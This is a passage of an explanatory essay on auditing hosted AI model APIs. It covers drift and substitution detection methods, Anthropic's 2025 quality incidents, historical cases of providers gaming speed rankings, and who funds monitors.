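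Moonshot released a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier with its later model K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces the verifier to users' complaints about strange benchmark scores. Many of these users had chosen the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot began to enforce the right ones on its own service. It then compared other providers' services with its own and found widespread differences. The verifier first checks that a provider enforces the settings, then tests it on reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, a mathematics exam with very long answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot included the exam because long answers reveal faults in quantization and in the model's working memory that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

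Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can test their systems before customers arrive, and it plans a public leaderboard. Moonshot is well placed to find the cause of a fault, but it competes with the companies it grades.

Moonshot AI's verifier uses the company's own service as its baseline, but the files Moonshot publishes can also be faulty. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer used the verifier to look for tool-calling faults in vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The article recommends using versions of Kimi K2 with an updated chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. That template comes with the model, so at least some of the faults were in the files providers had downloaded.

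For a closed model, nobody outside can build a reference deployment. A monitor can still compare the service with its own past.

### The ChatGPT study of 2023

The best-known early attempt to check whether hosted models had changed was Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of the models behind ChatGPT on several kinds of task. Accuracy, formatting and responses to sensitive questions had all changed. Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

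The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. In one test, models had to say whether a number was prime, but the first version of the study used only primes. A model that couldn't tell primes from composites would therefore have scored 100% if it called every number prime and zero if it called every number composite. In the programming test, the June model put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as it stood. The study counted this as a failure even if the program itself was correct.

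A later version of the study added composite numbers. Its researchers also read eight of the March model's worked answers, found the logic mostly sound, and counted seven correct conclusions. This is some evidence that the March model wasn't just guessing, but seven out of eight is compatible with a true rate of correct conclusions from about 47% to nearly 100%.

The criticism seems right, and it applies to any monitor that reports a fall in one score as a decline in quality. But for a customer whose program ran the code automatically, the new formatting marks were a real fault. As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study also compared openly different versions, so it didn't detect a secret change to a model.

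It is expensive to repeat such tests often. A project called DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### One letter an hour

Chauvin and colleagues found a way to check an endpoint for a tiny fraction of that. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, called log probabilities. A probability of 50%, for example, has a log probability of −0.69. Log probabilities are much more informative than the chosen token because they can shift long before the chosen token changes.

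The method works as follows:

1. The tracker sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. It does this every hour, because the numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next even if nobody has changed the model.
3. For each token, it averages the latest 24 readings and the 24 before them. If a reading doesn't include a token, the tracker uses the lowest value in that reading.
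4. It takes the difference between the two averages for each token, ignoring the sign, and averages these differences across all the tokens. The result is a single number, *S*.

With only three tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Average yesterday | Average today | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| "I" | −1.5 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| "It" | −3.0 | −3.6 | 0.6 |

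*S* is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.3. The tracker can use a permutation test to judge whether 0.3 is large. It pools the 48 readings, randomly splits them into two groups of 24, and recalculates *S*, repeating the split and calculation thousands of times. If only 1% of the splits give 0.3 or more, random fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models. They gave some a little extra training, added random noise to others, and deleted some of the weights in the rest. An altered model produced a higher *S* than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for a test of 100 algebra questions was 87.8%, which isn't clearly worse given the margins of error. The new method's advantages were that it could often detect a single step of extra training and that a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's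 prices would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

They then followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, with nine suspected changes in 4.1 endpoint-years of tracking, and OpenAI had none in 6.9.

Thirty-four of the 37 changes were on open-weight models, partly because most of the tracked endpoints served such models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which probably account for all the closed-model endpoints, made up about a quarter of the tracking time. After adjusting for tracking time, open-weight endpoints still changed roughly four times as often as closed ones. Although a published model's weights are fixed, a provider can still change the software and hardware used to run it.

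The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed or denied them. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate what share of the 37 alarms were correct. An alarm also doesn't show that quality fell. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

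### Forty-five false alarms a day

Testing hourly creates a problem that a one-off test doesn't have. At a threshold of 1%, an endpoint that hasn't changed will still raise an alarm once in every hundred tests. With 189 endpoints and 24 tests a day, that is

189 × 24 × 0.01 ≈ 45 false alarms a day

At the rate that Chauvin and colleagues observed, 189 endpoints would have one real change every two days or so. There would be about 100 false alarms for each real one, and anyone receiving them would soon stop reading. To get only one false alarm a month across all the endpoints, the threshold would have to be about 0.0007%. (Successive tests share most of their readings, so false alarms would come in clusters, but their average number would be the same.)

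For the live endpoints, the researchers therefore replaced the 1% threshold with a much stricter rule. *S* had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint and greater than 1.0. A difference of 1.0 between log probabilities means that a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of 2.7, so the typical token on the list had to shift by more than that before the system reported a change.

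The live rule makes the 37 alarms much more believable, but it loses most of the sensitivity shown in the laboratory. It would almost certainly miss a single step of extra training, so the true number of changes could be much higher than 37.

The method also looks only at the first token. Chauvin and colleagues argue that changes rarely leave that token unaffected, but results from the accuracy index suggest this isn't true of the faults that hurt customers most. The first token stays the same if a provider introduces a cap of 16,384 tokens, or if a new version of its software starts to garble tool calls after the model has written them. The tracker would miss both faults, while the accuracy tests would find them at the next refresh. A cheap tracker is still useful for deciding when to run the expensive tests, but it shouldn't be the only trigger.

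Access also limits these checks. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, which made each check more expensive.

### Border inputs and Stability Monitor

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without log probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, so a small change to the model usually has no visible effect. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic decide which one the model chooses.

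Suppose two tokens are tied, and a change to the model then raises the score of one of them by a small amount *d*. At temperature *t*, the model will choose that token with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*t*))

If *d* is 0.01 and the temperature is 1, the probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take many thousands of requests to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. A prompt that used to give two different answers now almost always gives the same one, and a few requests are enough to notice.

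To find border inputs, the software sends thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one on 78% of 131 endpoints. It then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record the normal mix of answers, and later checks for changes by sending five of these prompts three times each. Using five prompts makes the check more reliable, because a single prompt split evenly between two answers gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time. In their live trial, the researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

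The trial covered 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. One matched an announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that this change had been public all along, though a customer who didn't read the announcements would have missed it. Chauvin thinks small changes are fine if providers disclose them, so that customers can check their own work.

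Hourly monitoring by this method would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method can't identify the cause of a change. A change may also remove the old ties, so the software may have to search for new ones.

Stability Monitor, the system that detected Parasail's hardware change, sends the same fixed prompts to every endpoint. It converts the replies in each fingerprint into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures the distance between two fingerprints. A permutation test estimates how likely a distance at least that large would be if nothing had changed.

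The system limits false alarms by adding up evidence over time, much like the gambler's score for auditing token counts. Either one very unusual fingerprint or a run of mildly unusual ones can push the total past a threshold. The system then declares a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested this on models they ran themselves. They replaced a Qwen model with a Llama model, moved to a newer version, switched the serving software, and quantized a model from 16 bits to 8. The system detected each of these changes with the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, which would take four and a half days at one fingerprint every six hours. These are single examples on fairly small models, so they show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

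Because every provider receives the same prompts, the system can also compare providers. It calculates how far each provider's replies are from the pooled replies of the others, then divides that distance by the median provider's. This comparison needs no reference deployment, but the majority can be wrong. If most providers used the same faulty chat template, one that had fixed it would look like the outlier.

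### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* later gave an unusually detailed account of what had happened:

| Fault | Models | From | First fix | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers |
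| Faulty settings on some of Google's chips | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| A compiler bug in the step that chooses tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25–26 August | 4 September | Sometimes dropped the likeliest token |

Anthropic's own tests missed these faults. The company blames noisy evaluations and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation until late in the month. Anthropic's status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

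An uptime monitor would most likely have recorded no problem, because the affected requests still returned replies. Accuracy tests would have struggled too. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if all those answers had been wrong, a test score would have fallen by less than 1%, well inside the margin of error of today's accuracy index. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. If it made one in four of those answers wrong, the score in that hour would have fallen by 4%, about the limit of what the index can detect with thousands of questions.

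Stability Monitor's 800 requests would have included about six misrouted ones in early August and 128 in the worst hour. Six would have been too few to distinguish from random variation. 128 might have triggered an alarm if the wrong servers also answered short prompts differently, but Anthropic didn't report whether they did. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server. About 30% of the people using its programming tool, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted, and some had many more. A monitor with a single account could have kept reaching a correct server and missed the problem.

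The stray characters would have been easier to find with enough text. A monitor that already stores the replies from its speed tests could search the answers to English questions for Thai letters with little extra work. If the fault affected one reply in 1,000, the monitor would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing an affected one. Anthropic has since added a similar check before it releases new software.

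Border inputs might have caught the compiler bug, since they depend on the step that went wrong. Log-probability tracking could easily have missed it, because the model's probabilities can be correct while the software picks the wrong token. But the bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, which an outside tester can't control, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A method that only flags persistent changes would probably have treated these failures as noise.

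Comparing platforms would have had a better chance of detecting the faults. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude, and the character and compiler bugs affected neither service. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Nobody outside Anthropic can run a reference copy of Claude, but a monitor could have sent the same prompts to all three services every day. The replies would always have differed slightly because the services use different hardware, but a sudden increase in that difference in the last week of August would have pointed to a fault in Anthropic's own service.

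## How providers can favour the tester, and how testers detect it

A provider that recognises a monitor's probes can give them better service than ordinary customers get, at very little cost. Suppose a machine handles 64 requests at once and writes each reply at 40 tokens per second, or 2,560 tokens per second in total. With eight requests at once, it might write each reply at 120 tokens per second but only 960 in total, so each token costs about 2.7 times as much. Few providers would run such small batches for everyone at the normal price. But if the monitor sends one request in 10,000, doing so for the monitor alone adds less than 0.02% to the provider's costs and triples its published speed.

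Network engineers argued about a milder version of this in 1997, and the magazine that published the test took the side of the cheats.

### The backbone ranking of 1997

That June, *Boardwatch* and Keynote published a ranking of 29 American internet backbones, the long-distance networks that carry traffic between smaller ones. Keynote's machines in 27 cities had downloaded 10,000 bytes from each network's own web server every 15 minutes from 20 April to 20 May. Keynote multiplied each download time by five to approximate a full page with pictures. The networks' averages ranged from 1.5 to 26.8 seconds.

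Network operators criticised the ranking on the mailing list of the North American Network Operators' Group. Michael Dillon (1997) of Priori Networks disputed Keynote's assumption that a provider would put its own website in the best spot on its network. His company's web server would sit in the office, at the end of a 1.5-megabit T1 line, while customers' servers would be in the same room as a backbone router. Dillon also pointed out that multiplying the time for a fifth of a page does not give the time for a full one. Richard White (1997), who worked in support at a ranked network called Digex, agreed that providers kept the best locations for customers. Craig Huegen (1997) complained that *Boardwatch* had set out to measure backbones but had measured the web servers attached to them.

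Some of the criticism was wrong, including George Herbert's (1997) argument that a network could come top while disconnected from the rest of the internet. Keynote's machines were spread over several companies' networks, so nearly all their downloads from a disconnected network would have failed. Sean Doran (1997) defended timing the whole trip. He thought a network deserved a lower rating if its routing policy sent traffic through a competitor's congested lines, because people would wait longer for the pages it hosted.

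*Boardwatch*'s editor, Jack Rickard, tested the main objection. Digex had named two customers' sites, Nike's and Forbes's, that it considered better placed than its own. Keynote's machines timed all three for five days, and Rickard posted the figures in *Keynote/Boardwatch Results* (1997). He concluded that the choice of server made little difference, and that any difference was generally the opposite of what the engineers had argued.

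His city-by-city figures are less kind to him. Downloads to Salt Lake City and Portland averaged between 37 and 89 seconds whichever site they came from, and those two cities dominate the overall averages. Recalculating without them gives a different order:

| Site on Digex's network | Average, all cities | Average without Salt Lake City and Portland |
|---|---|---|
| Digex's own | 11.3 seconds | 7.4 seconds |
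| Nike | 9.9 seconds | 5.7 seconds |
| Forbes | 11.5 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

Both customers' sites were faster than Digex's own, by 23% and 12%, as the engineers had predicted. Rickard was right that this is small beside an 18-fold range between networks, but it would have mattered near the top of the table. In the autumn edition, Savvis came first with 4.905 seconds and UUNET fourth with 5.912, according to a news story that the internet researcher k claffy (1997) forwarded to the list. A 23% improvement would have put UUNET first.

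Some evidence that Rickard hadn't looked for also supported him. In an exchange with Joseph Klein (1997), Chris Icide reported that Nap.Net's website had been connected through 22 of the 24 channels of a T1 line during the test period and had still beaten the average. Such a line can send 10,000 bytes in about 0.06 seconds, while a typical download took about two seconds before Keynote multiplied it. Unless the line was busy, most of the delay must have come from somewhere else.

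### When beating the test helps customers

On 8 July Avi Freedman (1997), whose company Netaxs also ran a network, half-jokingly proposed putting the Netaxs home page on all of the company's core routers. Each test machine would then reach the nearest copy and bypass much of the network. Freedman asked Rickard for the test machines' addresses so that people could "tune" for them. Pete Bowden (1997) had already posted a list, most of it copied from Keynote's website.

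Rickard (1997) replied that cheating was "of course encouraged". He argued that anyone who found a way to beat the test had found a way to make the web look faster to its users. If keeping copies in several places improved the results, a provider could sell that arrangement to its customers at a higher price, with data to show its value. He had told Huegen earlier that any movement in a network's results, "however achieved", was an improvement for end users.

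That is true for people who visit the measured page. But hardly anyone chose a backbone in order to look at its home page. Keynote offered the ranking as a guide for companies deciding where to put their own websites, and those companies gained only if they got the same improvement. Providers of AI models have the same range of options:

| What the provider does | Who gets better service |
|---|---|
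| Buys better connections to other networks | Every customer |
| Copies its own home page to all its core routers | Visitors to that page, and customers only if it sells them the same thing |
| Adds machines near the monitor's vantage point | Customers in that region |
| Tunes its speculative decoding to the kind of text the monitor sends | Customers with similar text |
| Runs smaller batches for the monitor's account | The monitor |

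Rickard's argument works for the top row but fails completely for the bottom one, which also leaves buyers worse off because they choose a provider for a speed they won't get. The rows between are harder to judge because they are real improvements, and a provider may have honest reasons for all of them, but they raise the published number by more than they help the average customer. They also take effort that providers could spend on other work. Myk O'Leary (1997), a system administrator, hoped that providers had better things to do than upgrade their own web servers for a survey.

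A monitor can welcome attempts to beat its test only if providers can't improve their scores without improving the service customers buy. That depends on the test's design. Varied prompts help because the easiest way for a provider to respond quickly to all kinds of text is to make the service itself faster.

By its third index, which covered 39 networks in the winter of 1997–98, Keynote was inviting every provider to name the fastest site on its network. This was fairer to a company like Priori, whose home page was in an office, but it meant that the ranking compared sites chosen for their speed. Wired News' *Does the Internet Backbone Index Have a Spine?* (1998) quotes a former engineer at one of the networks who had supplied the address of a site with copies on both coasts. Dillon alleged that some providers had rigged their setups to look good on the test, though he doesn't seem to have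 named any. CompuServe came first. One engineer said this was because CompuServe sold content and so tuned its web servers carefully, whereas Sprint left its site to the marketing group.

In *keynotefootnote* (1997), claffy thought that Keynote's ranking measured at best how well a provider hosted websites at one location. But claffy criticized the engineers just as strongly, because customers badly wanted a neutral measure and the networks hadn't cooperated to produce one, so Keynote had filled the gap.

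### Two sets of rules against special treatment

The FCC's broadband programme started from a worse position than Keynote because the internet providers knew who the testers were. SamKnows had to identify each volunteer to the provider to check the volunteer's plan. The FCC therefore relied on its *Code of Conduct* (2010), a promise dated 7 October and signed by twenty-two companies and organisations, including most of the large internet providers.

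Artificial Analysis has Integrity Terms, which providers acknowledge when they submit an endpoint. The two documents deal with the same temptation quite differently:

| Issue | FCC code | Artificial Analysis' terms |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a breach | Acting, or failing to act, with the *intention* of changing or tampering with results | *Serving* the monitor's traffic differently from ordinary traffic |
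| Identifying the tester | No rule, since providers knew the volunteers | Banned if the provider then serves the traffic differently, whether it goes by account, key, network address, headers, content or traffic pattern |
| Separate resources | No specific rule | No hardware, capacity, queues or regions that aren't generally available |
| Batch size and load | No specific rule | Must be representative of ordinary traffic |
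| Model, precision and context length | Not applicable | Must match the advertised offering, and the provider must confirm them on request |
| What remains allowed | Normal business changes, even for groups that include volunteers, and some repairs for individual volunteers | Features open to every developer on equivalent terms, such as caching |
| Publicity | No data or statements before the FCC's own release | No rule |
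| Who must comply | Employees, agents and representatives | Employees, contractors, advisers and affiliates who know of the measurement |
| Checks and penalties | None in the code | Test accounts, then anything from withheld results to suspension and public disclosure |

The top row matters most. An outsider can measure whether two accounts get different service, but can't measure what a company intended. Under the FCC's code, a provider that improved a neighbourhood full of volunteers could say that it had planned the work anyway, and the code explicitly allowed changes consistent with "normal business practices". (New York's attorney general later accused Time Warner Cable, a signatory, of manipulating the results, in a case against the company and its new owner, Charter.)

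Under the rule on repairs, a provider could fix a volunteer's line if the volunteer asked, or if it learned of the fault outside the trial, but it couldn't use the trial data to find slow homes and fix those. Such repairs would make the volunteers unrepresentative of other customers, though Rickard would presumably have approved of them because real people would get faster internet. Suppose that 5 of the 45 volunteers on a plan have old modems that halve their speed. Replacing those five modems raises the measured average from 94% of the advertised speed to 100%, while 11% of the other customers on the plan still have old modems.

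The technical appendix to the FCC's first broadband report gives further reasons why gaming would be difficult. Providers didn't learn which measuring device was in which home, and they couldn't tie specific results to a volunteer. Most had hundreds of volunteers scattered across their territory, which made it hard to improve service for them without improving it for everyone. This argument is convincing for congestion, which affects whole neighbourhoods. It's much less convincing for anything a provider can set for each customer, such as the speed limit on a line, because a provider with a list of the volunteers' names could raise their limits without knowing which device each one had.

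AI monitoring is even easier to game, since a provider may need to recognise only one account. That is probably why Artificial Analysis' terms are much more detailed, but they also have weaknesses. "Ordinary traffic" has no fixed batch size, because batches shrink at quiet hours, so a provider accused of favouring the monitor could say that the test happened to arrive at a quiet time. The penalties are also all discretionary, since each is worded as something Artificial Analysis "may" do.

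### Paired tests

A good way to catch special treatment is to send two requests that differ only in whether the provider can recognise them. Wehe, an app developed by researchers at Northeastern University, does this to find out whether an internet provider slows down particular services. M-Lab's *WeHe* describes the procedure:

1. The app replays traffic recorded from a real service such as YouTube, with the original packet sizes and timing.
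2. It replays the same traffic with every bit inverted. The volume and timing stay the same, but the provider can't tell which service the data belongs to.
3. It repeats both replays and compares the speeds with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

Wehe reports different treatment only if the gap is statistically significant, the comparison passes a 95% consistency threshold, and the average speeds differ by more than 10%. These conditions keep it from reporting ordinary network noise as different treatment, but they also make it miss a 9% slowdown. The app also can't detect a provider that slows everything equally, since both replays would slow down.

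Inverting the bits of a prompt would change the model's task, so Artificial Analysis varies the account instead. It sends identical requests from its main account and from independent accounts that it creates and uses as an ordinary developer would. If the results differ materially, it investigates before drawing conclusions.

If an endpoint's speed varies by 20% from run to run, and the monitor compares 20 independent runs from each account, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12%. A provider that made the main account 10% faster would go undetected about two times in three. Running the test every six hours for a month cuts the margin to about 5%. Even if all the providers are honest, a monitor that checks 1,000 endpoints using a two-sided test at the 5% significance level will find about 25 that seem to favour its main account by chance.

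Sending both requests at the same moment would cancel out much of the variation, because the provider would be under the same load for both. It would also tend to reveal the test, because two unrelated developers rarely submit the same 100,000-token document within a few seconds of each other. A provider that noticed could add the second account to its list.

Identical requests have another weakness, which is that the provider may recognise the prompts rather than the account:

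| What the provider recognises | Main account, usual prompts | Anonymous account, same prompts | Anonymous account, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account | Favoured | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| The prompts | Favoured | Favoured | Ordinary |
| The network the probes come from | Favoured | Favoured, if sent from the same network | Favoured, if sent from the same network |

Comparing the first two kinds of request detects a provider that favours the tester's account. It misses one that recognises the prompts, because both accounts then get the same favour. Drawing prompts from a large pool makes them harder to recognise, but every endpoint in a run gets the same ones, on a regular schedule. Artificial Analysis also publishes the cloud region that its benchmark runs in, much as Keynote published its machines' addresses. A tester would do well to send some of the anonymous requests from elsewhere,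 with prompts that the main account has never used but that match its usual ones in length and type.

A monitor can also disguise its requests by sending them through OpenRouter with fallbacks switched off, so the provider sees them mixed with requests from the router's other customers. The router adds some delay, so the speeds aren't directly comparable with those from an account with the provider, but a sudden gap between the two would still be suspicious.

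### No confirmed case so far

As of early December 2026, no provider has been publicly confirmed to have given an AI monitor special treatment. Artificial Analysis reserves the right to name providers that do this, but it names none in its published terms or method.

This is only weak evidence that providers treat testers like other customers. A boost of a few percent is hard to detect, and a monitor that detects one can re-measure from an ordinary account and publish that result. Artificial Analysis's terms would let it do this without telling anyone why the number had changed.

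The nearest public case comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two replies without knowing which models wrote them. Meta acknowledged that it had deployed a version of Llama 4 optimised for this benchmark, as The Decoder reported, and the ordinary version did markedly worse. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that one provider had tested 27 private variants before making a model public. Choosing the best of 27 scores inflates the result even if no variant is tuned for the benchmark. If all the variants were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average.

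Meta's case shows that a large company was willing to submit a different model from the one its customers would get when a ranking was at stake. This differs from recognising a monitor's requests, because the model was openly on the leaderboard under a similar name and people could vote on it.

### Tests that resemble ordinary use

Many cheap checks of a model's identity are easy to recognise, because few real customers send the letter "x" every hour or the same short prompt 50 times in a row. A dishonest seller could forward these requests to the genuine model and answer everyone else with a cheaper one.

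*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a check that avoids such patterns. The tester sends an ordinary prompt once to the endpoint and many times to a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores each reply by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely tokens the reply's tokens typically fall, then finds where the endpoint's score ranks among the trusted copy's scores.

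Suppose the trusted copy writes 99 replies to each prompt. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, its reply is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Over 100 different prompts, about 10 of its replies should land in each tenth of the ranking. The "uniformity" in the test's name refers to this even spread. Suppose the provider instead answers 10% of requests with another model, whose replies always land in the most unusual tenth. The expected number there rises from 10 to 19, and an honest endpoint would rarely produce a count that high. If only half of the substitute's replies land there, the expected number is 14, and an honest endpoint would produce 14 or more about one time in eight. The tester would then need several hundred prompts to be sure.

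The method detected quantized models, models with harmful extra training and outright replacements. It needs a trusted copy, so it works only for open-weight models. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works. Such a provider might use the genuine model only for prompts that would expose the substitute.

For closed models, a tester can sometimes use the creator's own service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) does this to check relays (gateways). It looks for obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper model tends to answer differently. The questions look like normal use, and the tester can keep generating new ones, so a relay can't rely on memorising a list. In tests on 16 endpoints, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a relay money and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine comparisons.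 With so few genuine comparisons, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, and a false alarm could ruin an honest company's reputation.

A seller can also save money by cheating only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be atypical of the advertised model at any temperature, rather than for a shift in the average. With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Existing methods had no chance of detecting it when set to tolerate the same legitimate differences between honest endpoints. The false-alarm rate on the 26 honest endpoints was at most 6.9%. At 6.9%, a weekly audit would wrongly flag an honest provider three or four times a year, so an alarm should lead to more testing before anyone publishes it.

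A provider may also substitute models only on certain subjects. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) simulates a provider that sends half of all questions about colours and numbers to a cheaper model and handles everything else honestly. A tester who never asked about colours or numbers would miss the substitution. The auditor therefore chooses new prompts based on the replies so far, and accumulates evidence in the same way as the gambler's score for auditing token counts. Across five routing scenarios, the audit needed 23 to 50 queries when the auditor had correctly guessed the substitute in advance, and 36 to 218 when the auditor had to learn the difference along the way. The version that relied on an advance guess failed when the guess was wrong.

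### What software can't settle

All of these tests have the same limit. Suppose a provider substitutes a share *ρ* of ordinary requests but recognises a share *r* of the tester's, and always handles those honestly. The tester then sees substitution in only

*ρ* × (1 − *r*)

of its replies. The number of requests needed to detect a small share grows roughly with one over its square. If 200 requests are enough to detect 10% substitution, and the provider learns to recognise 70% of the probes, the visible share falls to 3% and the tester needs about 2,200. If the provider recognises every probe, the tester receives nothing but genuine replies. No analysis of the text can then help, however many requests the tester sends.

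Even when a provider does not favour the tester, the evidence of model identity is only statistical. Honest endpoints differ in hardware and serving software, and a test that allows for those differences will also pass a substitute model that is similar enough. Log probabilities would make the comparison more precise, but a dishonest provider could fabricate them.

The alternative is to get evidence from the machine itself. Hardware attestation uses a processor with a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. For a hosted model, it could work like this:

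1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that chip's signatures.
2. When the provider loads its software and the model's weights into the protected area, the machine calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of them changes.
3. The customer sends a random number. The chip signs the number together with the hash, so the provider can't reuse an old answer.
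4. The customer checks the signature, then compares the hash with the one for the published model and software.
5. The chip also signs an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area. The customer encrypts its requests with that key, so no other machine can read them.

The last step lets each customer check its own requests, so it no longer matters much whether the provider can recognise a monitor. Without this step, a provider could reserve one machine for inspections, run the service on it as advertised, and serve customers from other machines.

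This would be far stronger evidence than a rank test, but the provider has to agree to it, and somebody has to inspect the software behind the hash. Serving software changes often, and somebody has to approve a new hash after every update. For a closed model, the creator could publish a hash without publishing the weights. Customers would then know whether they were getting the same model as last month, though they would have to take the creator's word for what that model was. The provider also has physical possession of the machine, and researchers have extracted secrets from supposedly protected hardware by tampering with it.

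Accuracy tests remain necessary even with attestation, because the signature will still be valid if the approved software garbles tool calls or cuts replies off at 16,384 tokens. A provider could also prove that it runs the genuine model for everyone and still put the monitor's requests in batches of eight and customers' requests in batches of 64, unless the protected software also controlled how requests were grouped.

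## Who pays the monitor, and why anyone should believe it

Most buyers can't repeat a monitor's tests or inspect a provider's machines. If a ranking puts one endpoint far ahead of another, they have to trust that the monitor measured both fairly. One reason to doubt it is that most of the people willing to pay for measurement have an interest in the result.

### Who pays for measurement

| Who pays | Example | What the payer wants | Main risk |
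|---|---|---|---|
| The measured company, for its own use | Keynote's website clients | To find its own faults | Other buyers never see the results |
| The measured company, for publicity | Internet providers that use Ookla's awards | To win | The monitor creates contests that its clients can win |
| A regulator | SamKnows' work for the FCC | Evidence for policy | Budget cuts, and a need for the providers' cooperation |
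| Sellers, through commissions | Price-comparison sites | Sales | The site favours offers that pay it |
| Readers | Consumer Reports | Reliable advice | Too little money for frequent tests |

Keynote's clients had good reason to want accurate figures, because flattering ones wouldn't have helped them repair a slow page. A company has less reason to want accuracy when it pays for a result to show other people. Ookla sells data to internet providers and licenses its awards for their advertisements. It could measure every speed honestly and still please its clients by giving awards in many categories. If four equally good networks compete in ten independent categories, each has a 94% chance of winning at least one. When the FCC planned its broadband programme, commercial testers treated their methods and sampling as business secrets, according to Burger and colleagues, so outsiders were unlikely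 to spot such problems.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows how bad the conflict of interest can get. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because several rules changed at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors.

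A regulator has less reason to favour any one company. SamKnows promises in its *Regulatory Project Principles* to publish its methods, leave ownership of the data to the regulator and keep advertising out of the project. But SamKnows now belongs to Cisco, which sells network equipment to internet providers. The FCC also needed the providers' goodwill, since they could leave its programme at any time. It kept the number of subscribers on each plan confidential to encourage them to take part. Its report weighted plans by those numbers, so outsiders with all the raw data still couldn't reproduce the graphs of each provider's average performance.

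Price-comparison sites usually charge readers nothing and earn a commission when a reader buys. Routers have a milder conflict of interest. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on credits, so it earns more when customers spend more. This gives it a slight reason to prefer expensive providers, although it favours cheap ones by default.

A monitor that is independent of the companies it measures has one less motive to bend its results, but it can still get them wrong. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, gets much of its money from members, buys the products it tests in ordinary shops and takes no advertising from their makers. But in 2007 it reported that most of the infant car seats it had tested failed in side crashes at 38 miles per hour. The US road-safety regulator found that the tests had simulated crashes at more than 70, and Consumer Reports withdrew the article about two weeks after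 publishing it.

### How Artificial Analysis makes its money

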